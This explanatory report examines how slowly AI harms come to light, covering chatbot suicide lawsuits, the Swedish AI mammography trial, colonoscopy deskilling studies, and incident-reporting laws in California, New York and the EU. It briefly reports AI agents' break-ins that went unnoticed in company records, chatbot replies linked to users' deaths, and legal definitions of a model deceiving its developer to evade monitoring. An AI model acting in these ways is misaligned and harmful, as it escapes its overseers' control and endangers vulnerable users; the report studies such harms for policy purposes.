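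Both sides in a lawsuit can use the same transcript as evidence. In a court filing of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that his parents had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. A jury would have to decide whether the harmful replies mattered more than the helpful ones, and it could not do so by counting messages alone.

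Companies have raised other defences. Character.AI argued that free-speech law protected its chatbot's output, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground. CNA reports that in the Nelson case, an OpenAI spokesperson said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The parents' complaint cites a California law that stops AI companies from arguing that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, but the parents still have to prove that the chatbot caused it.

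Retiring a model can make harms harder to attribute to it. Anthropic learned much about its agents' break-ins by restarting the model from points in the transcript and changing its input. The same test could show whether the harmful replies in a conversation that ended in a death were typical of the model or rare. But outsiders can't run it on GPT-4o unless OpenAI gives them access.

Courts have answered few of these questions. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents the Habib family, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, over Mathias Habib's death and harm to other people's mental health. Later that month, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied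 To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the company over advice about her medication.

### Recognising a crisis before the harm

Lawsuits can compensate families and push companies to change, but they come too late for the person who died. Psychosis is treatable, so recognising it a few weeks sooner could prevent much of the damage. The earliest evidence is in the conversation, which the company's software can read as the user types. If the Habib family's account is right, an explicit warning sign was on file for 23 days.

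If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A reviewer who checked 50 of them each working day would get through 250 a week, so OpenAI would need about 4,800 reviewers to check everyone. False alarms also do harm, because a message to a parent or the police can endanger someone who had good reason to keep a conversation private, and people who expect to be reported may stop mentioning how they feel. OpenAI's October 2025 changes mostly avoid these problems by acting inside the conversation. ChatGPT now offers crisis lines more widely, suggests breaks during long sessions and passes sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures need no human reviewer, but they don't alert the user's family.

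## Missed cancers and lost skills when doctors use AI

Researchers investigating chatbot delusions had to work backwards from cases nobody had planned for. In breast screening, doctors already knew how a missed cancer comes to light and roughly how long that takes, so when Swedish hospitals began testing AI in 2021, researchers could design the study to allow for that delay.

Breast screening uses X-ray images called mammograms to look for cancer in women without symptoms. If nobody notices a cancer on the mammogram, the woman gets the all-clear and the tumour keeps growing. She may find a lump a year later. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, so a mistake can take about two years to show.

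Some interval cancers were invisible at screening or developed afterwards, so an interval cancer doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that classed only about 20–30% of interval cancers as missed at screening. To find out whether AI causes more cancers to be missed, researchers have to compare the interval cancer rate in women screened with AI with the rate in similar women screened without it.

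### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, known as MASAI. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas.

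This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, but it left most women in the AI group without a second reader, who might have noticed what the first overlooked. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers.

Because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, a non-inferiority trial tests whether the data rule out a worsening larger than a margin set in advance. The margin is the largest worsening the researchers would accept. Here it was 20%. The rate without AI turned out to be 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed for about 0.35 more per 1,000.

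The rate with AI was 1.55 per 1,000, 12% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18. The interval includes 1, so the reduction could be due to chance, but its upper end is below 1.20, so AI screening passed the test. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

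The range is wide because interval cancers are rare. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, which reproduces the published interval. By the same arithmetic, if AI screening were exactly as good as the standard method, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing. For an 80% chance, each group would need

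2 × 2.8²/(ln 1.2)² ≈ 470 interval cancers

and so about 270,000 women. The trial passed because the AI group did somewhat better than the other, whether through luck or because the AI helped.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got the all-clear.

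Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Even if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, these extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of them may have been growing too slowly ever to make the woman ill, and finding those would not help her. But sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Both results favour the AI, although the numbers are small.

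### What the interim results could show

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2021 | The trial enrols its first women |
| 7 December 2022 | Enrolment ends |
| 2023 | The researchers publish detection rates for the first 80,033 women |
| December 2024 | Two years have passed since the last women enrolled |
| 2025 | The researchers publish detection rates for all the women |
| January 2026 | The researchers publish the rates of interval cancers |

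The results were published four years and nine months after the first screening. Enrolment took 20 months, waiting for interval cancers to appear took up to 24 more, and analysis and publication took just over a year.

Detection rates were available much sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the 2023 figures as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures were enough to rule out a collapse in detection, which would have been a reason to stop the trial. The increase was clear by the 2025 analysis. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts it at 29%, with a confidence interval of 9% to 51%.

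But a higher detection rate doesn't guarantee fewer missed cancers. If the AI helps radiologists find many slow-growing tumours, but they miss a few fast-growing ones that a second reader would have caught, both detection and interval cancers would rise. In 2023, many of the women had been screened less than two years earlier, so nobody could yet rule this out.

According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have adopted AI anyway, largely because they are short of staff. The trial's results suggest that their patients came to no harm, but the programmes were taking a risk. Norway's programme screens about 250,000 women a year. If a programme of that size had introduced AI in April 2021, and AI had raised interval cancers by 20%, there would have been about 90 extra cases a year and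 more than 400 by January 2026, including some not yet diagnosed. The same increase would have meant about 19 extra cases in the trial's AI group.

### A newer version of the AI

The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, the same month the last women completed their two years of follow-up. By the time the final results came out, hospitals could buy a version the trial had not tested.

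Researchers can learn something about the new version without waiting another five years by testing it on old mammograms from women whose outcomes are already known. Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 mammograms that Norway's screening programme had taken between 2009 and 2018. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version gave it to 93.5%. For the 200 interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%.

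The total number of interval cancers scored 10 barely changed because the new version raised 23 to that score and dropped 24 below it. It also lowered the scores of 11 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under the trial's rules, a mammogram that drops from 10 to 9 gets one reader instead of two, so an update that is better on average can still make screening worse for some women.

A test on stored images would probably expose a serious fault in a new version within weeks, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. The new version gave a score of 10 to more of the mammograms that had led to false alarms (31.4%, up from 25.2%), and the effect on the number of healthy women called back for further tests is unknown.

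### Colonoscopies on days without AI

AI may also harm patients indirectly, by making doctors worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

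In late 2021, four Polish centres taking part in a trial introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopy. The trial switched the AI on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The nineteen doctors who performed them had each already done more than 2,000.

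| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI's marks become less attentive without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

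This kind of loss is hard to notice while the AI is on, because the AI finds some of what the doctor misses. If a centre had compared its days with and without AI in early 2022, it would have seen detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and might have concluded that the AI was helping. Only the rate from before AI was introduced suggests otherwise. It was higher than even the later rate with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

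Randomly assigning patients doesn't solve this problem if the same doctors treat both groups. Any loss of skill would worsen results in the group without AI and make the AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit found in earlier colonoscopy trials. Mammography trials could have the same bias.

The possible decline appeared within three months, but the study came out in August 2025, three years and eight months after the first centre introduced AI. For most of that time, the centres' own records contained the evidence.

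### Objections and later studies

The Polish study had no comparison group of centres working without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

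Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

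The drop may also matter less than it seems. Doctors found practically the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). If they did miss more growths, the additional ones were mostly less dangerous.

Later studies have not confirmed the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers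 adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results rule out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate. But Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both studies would fit a temporary drop in attention that ends when the AI is removed. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed more of those.

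A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of practice could have hidden a small loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

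In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team replies in *Reply to Henry and East* that these tumours averaged 2 cm across, a size at which the AI would hardly matter, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured. The team agrees that only much longer studies can show whether AI prevents cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cases of bowel cancer or deaths from it.

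The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary loss of attention among doctors who switch between working with and without AI is still plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one study, and its result has a serious rival explanation. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for randomised trials.

### Planning the follow-up in advance

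The Swedish researchers could estimate in 2021 when they would have an answer because they had defined the harm as a cancer diagnosed within a set period after screening. Cancer registries record diagnoses wherever they are made, so the count would include a woman who found a lump and was diagnosed at another hospital. The women screened without AI supplied the baseline rate. There is no such baseline when a company gives all its users the same persuasive chatbot.

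With such a plan, the answer takes at most as long as enrolment, follow-up and analysis combined. Only the follow-up depends on the disease. With four times as many screening sites, enrolment would have taken about five months instead of 20, and the answer could have come in 2024. A larger trial would also have been less likely to miss a real difference.

The same approach would work for doctors' skills and give results much faster. Health authorities could randomly choose which centres get the AI first and track detection on days without it. The centres still waiting would be the comparison group, and an event like the Polish suspension would affect both groups. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each group, and more in practice because results vary between doctors. Still, the four Polish centres did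 795 in about three months, so a few dozen centres could probably show within half a year whether doctors' skills decline.

Hospitals could also keep checking after the trial. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some skills is acceptable if doctors use the freed attention well, much as people rely on calculators. But they want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Otherwise, a hospital might not learn that its doctors had become worse until a cyber-attack or a computer failure took the AI away. Patients examined on practice days might lose some benefit from the AI.

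A planned follow-up limits the delay in detecting harm only for the harm it was designed to measure. The Swedish trial shows how well radiologists screen with AI, so we can't tell from its interval cancer rates whether they would still read mammograms as well without it.

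## Incident-reporting laws and the moment their deadlines start

Most AI products have no planned follow-up like the one in the Swedish screening trial, so their developers learn of slow harms by accident, if at all. New laws in the United States and Europe require developers that learn of a serious incident to tell the authorities within one to 15 days. How much difference these deadlines make depends on which event starts them and whether the harm counts as an incident.

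### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

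Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

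A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The single-incident requirement excludes most slow harms. If a chatbot worsened the health of 10,000 people over two years, each case would be a separate small incident, and none would qualify.

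New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines incidents in almost the same way as California's law, but its deadline is 72 hours. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, this period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* therefore warns companies not to assume that they can finish investigating before they report. California's law starts its deadline at "discovering" an incident but doesn't define the word, so a company there could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends.

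All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis or that the software has become better at detecting them. The count excludes users whose warning signs the software missed, and it doesn't show what happened to the users who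 were referred.

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. But the study lists incident reporting among the things still lacking for commercial chatbots.

### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any serious incident to the national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidance described by Latham & Watkins, the European Commission accepts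 an indirect causal link, such as an incorrect medical analysis that leads to harm.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days, according to the wording reproduced by Blue Note Logic. The limit for disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. A provider may submit an incomplete report first and add to it later.

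The outer limit means a provider can't wait for proof. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines start only when the provider both knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because a serious incident is by definition one that the AI system led to. A company that knows of a death but has no reason to connect it with its software isn't really aware of a serious incident.

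These rules are not yet fully in effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement applies to Chapter III of the Act and does not cover Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

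Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 and left unchanged could therefore treat applicants unfairly for years without triggering a report under Article 73. Special rules apply to systems used by public authorities.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

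### One flaw under four laws

Suppose a frontier developer sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use the EU treats as high-risk. Private ambulance companies in California, New York and the EU buy it when it goes on sale on 10 January 2028. A flaw makes the system misclassify the slurred speech of some stroke patients as drunkenness and give their calls a low priority. Installation takes several weeks, and the first patient dies because of the flaw on 1 March. On 1 September one of the developer's engineers notices a pattern in the calls and suspects the system. By 1 November a comparison with ambulance services that don't use the system has established the causal link.

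| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline in the example | Does the harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 16 September, or 16 November if only the confirmed link counts as discovery | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 4 September | Probably not |
| Article 73 | A suspected causal link, with an outer limit of 10 days from awareness | Immediately, and by 11 September at the latest | Yes |
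| SB 243 | Nothing, because the report is annual | None | No, since this isn't a companion chatbot |

The deaths probably don't count in California or New York because nobody lost control of the system, which ranked calls as intended, but badly. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue otherwise. If the deaths did count and the flaw was still putting patients at risk, the 24-hour rule would also require a warning to an authority by 2 September. Even 60 deaths would not count as a catastrophe under either law, since they would result from many separate calls and the system would have done none of the three listed things.

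If the same system had gone on sale in January 2027, before Article 73 applied, later deaths would be reportable under that article only if the developer had significantly changed the design.

In this example, the recognition delay is 184 days, and no deadline starts until it ends. If the flaw does harm at a steady rate until the day of the report, a company that uses all of California's 15 days allows 199 days of harm. New York's deadline would reduce the total by 6%, to 187 days. Recognising the flaw 30 days sooner would reduce it by 15%, even with California's longer deadline.

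### Whether the laws make anyone look

The deadlines limit only the disclosure delay, but other parts of these laws could shorten the recognition delay. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow it. New York's requirement is nearly identical, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). A developer that promises a thorough search for incidents therefore has to carry it out. But developers write their own frameworks, which need to cover only incidents serious enough to meet the law's definition.

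Neither state's law requires companies to search old transcripts. In 2026, evidence of the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents went unread in the companies' records for months. New York's reporting period would probably not have started during that time, even for an incident that qualified, because a company hasn't learned facts that nobody has read. A deadline that starts at discovery may also discourage a company from searching, since it has to report only what it finds.

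The EU goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems, under Article 72, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The amending law dropped the requirement to follow a Commission template for the monitoring plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies have more freedom to decide what to measure. In the ambulance example, a company could find the flaw within weeks if it compared the system's rankings with hospital diagnoses, but would miss it if it tracked only how quickly the system ranked calls.

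Late discovery also depends on old records. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the passages that developers black out of their published safety documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same rule in New York. Neither rule covers transcripts of what a model did. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If the ambulance software's provider kept its logs for only six months, then on 1 September, the day the engineer became suspicious, it could delete the log of the first fatal call.

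The deadlines also do little for the people harmed, because the reports go to government offices and neither deadline requires developers to notify victims. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records laws, but will produce anonymised summaries every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Some incidents may never be reported even to the authorities. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal, for example, injured nobody and would probably not have qualified under either state's law.

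Members of the public can also report suspected incidents in both states. In California they use the same online portal as developers, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A stroke patient's relative could therefore have filed a report in March. But officials have to review only the developers' reports, and anyone who files a report must explain why the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

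### How medicines regulators collect suspicions

Medicines regulators ask for reports much earlier. In the United States, doctors and patients can tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any suspected side effect. Manufacturers have 15 days to pass on reports of serious side effects that are not already on the drug's label. California also gives AI developers 15 days, but the drug manufacturer's deadline runs from when it receives the report. The rules define an adverse event as one associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Under a rule like this, a letter from the stroke patient's relative in March would have led to a report to the regulator by mid-April.

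A single report proves little, so regulators look for patterns. One method compares proportions. If 3% of reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about all other drugs, the ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate. This works even if nobody knows how many people take the drug, but publicity can distort it. The FDA therefore also uses a system called Sentinel, in which researchers use insurance claims and health records to compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't. This can reveal a harm that no individual doctor has connected with the drug.

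Medicines can still do harm for years before anyone stops it. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, on 20 May 1999. By March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients had shown more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the question. The drug's American label gained a warning in April 2002. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found roughly double the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

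The first strong evidence came after ten months, and the withdrawal after five years and four months. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to suspect that a painkiller had caused one. It would be just as hard to tell from individual reports that AI had caused loneliness or a change of political opinion. Reports should work better for harms that are otherwise rare, such as a delusion that developed during long conversations with a chatbot. Searching health records for harms from AI would be harder than for harms from medicines, because the records show prescriptions but rarely chatbot use.

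### Proposals to monitor AI in the same way

Williams and Scurrell want to adapt this kind of surveillance to AI, with outside bodies that don't depend on developers for money. Simulated users, including children and older people, would test a system continuously, and experts such as child psychologists would investigate whatever the simulations flagged. After release, monitors would compare each age group with its own baseline, because a sharp rise in conversation length might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

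They also propose basing reporting thresholds on the combined number of mild signals, as epidemiologists do, which would address the "single incident" problem in SB 53. Suppose a chatbot's users normally send 400 complaints a month about losing sleep. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 460, so 500 complaints would justify an investigation even if none of them was serious.

The proposal has not been tested, and its parts are not fully consistent. Williams and Scurrell would also weight findings by severity and by the vulnerability of the users, so a large number of mild events among less vulnerable people might not lead to action. They acknowledge that separating the effects of AI from other influences would remain hard, and that formal audits can become mere paperwork. Current practice is far from what they propose. In a survey they cite, fewer than half of organisations monitored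 the AI systems they were using, and only 9% of small firms did.

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) had earlier proposed that AI companies share data on who uses their models, how, and what harm follows. They point to a precedent in Britain, where card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the national statistics office. They also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow.

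### What incident databases miss

Without mandatory reports, researchers mostly rely on public incident databases. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These are raw counts, so they can't show whether AI has become more dangerous.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked the public AI Incident Database against an independent record, the mandatory reports that companies testing self-driving cars file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They divided the life of an AI hazard into six phases, much as epidemiologists divide an epidemic. They used statistical methods to infer the phase from the database alone, then compared the results with those from the mandatory reports.

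The two barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. Kappa is 0 when two methods agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement 30% of the time, for example, this kappa would mean agreement about 34% of the time.

This result concerns phases in one industry, so it doesn't show what share of individual incidents is missing from the database. The database still has some value, because experts who read the same data identified changes that did not show up in the statistics. But most of the harms in earlier sections have no mandatory reports to check against, so an equally poor inference about them would go unnoticed.

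Better data might not lead to action either. Abraham and colleagues found one clear change in the estimated risk for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). It rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. They conclude that even a reliable finding achieves little unless some institution is responsible for responding to it.

### Cost, privacy and too many reports

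Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU already demands too much of companies with high-risk systems, and that the postponement only delayed the problem. Continuous monitoring would add to these companies' costs. Lawmakers could limit the burden by requiring monitoring only from large companies, just as SB 53 fines only large companies, but small companies' products can also do harm.

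Privacy is a harder problem, because the best evidence of harm from a chatbot is often a private conversation. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would restrict political freedom. They mention, as an option, monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect private conversations but leave out most of the people who might become lonely, dependent or deluded.

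A rule that covered every suspicion could also overwhelm the authorities. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Reporting every such user each week would produce about 62 million reports a year, whereas the FDA receives around two million a year about all medicines. Gluck adds that developers may worry about unverified claims from the public.

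A narrower rule could require individual reports only for suspected serious outcomes, such as a hospital admission or a death, and regular statistics on everything milder. Medicines regulation already treats serious and minor side effects differently in this way. Monthly totals by age group would reveal far less about individual users than transcripts would, and could show a rise that no single report would. Someone outside the company would still have to check how it counted cases, because a company that stopped looking for signs of distress would report fewer of them.
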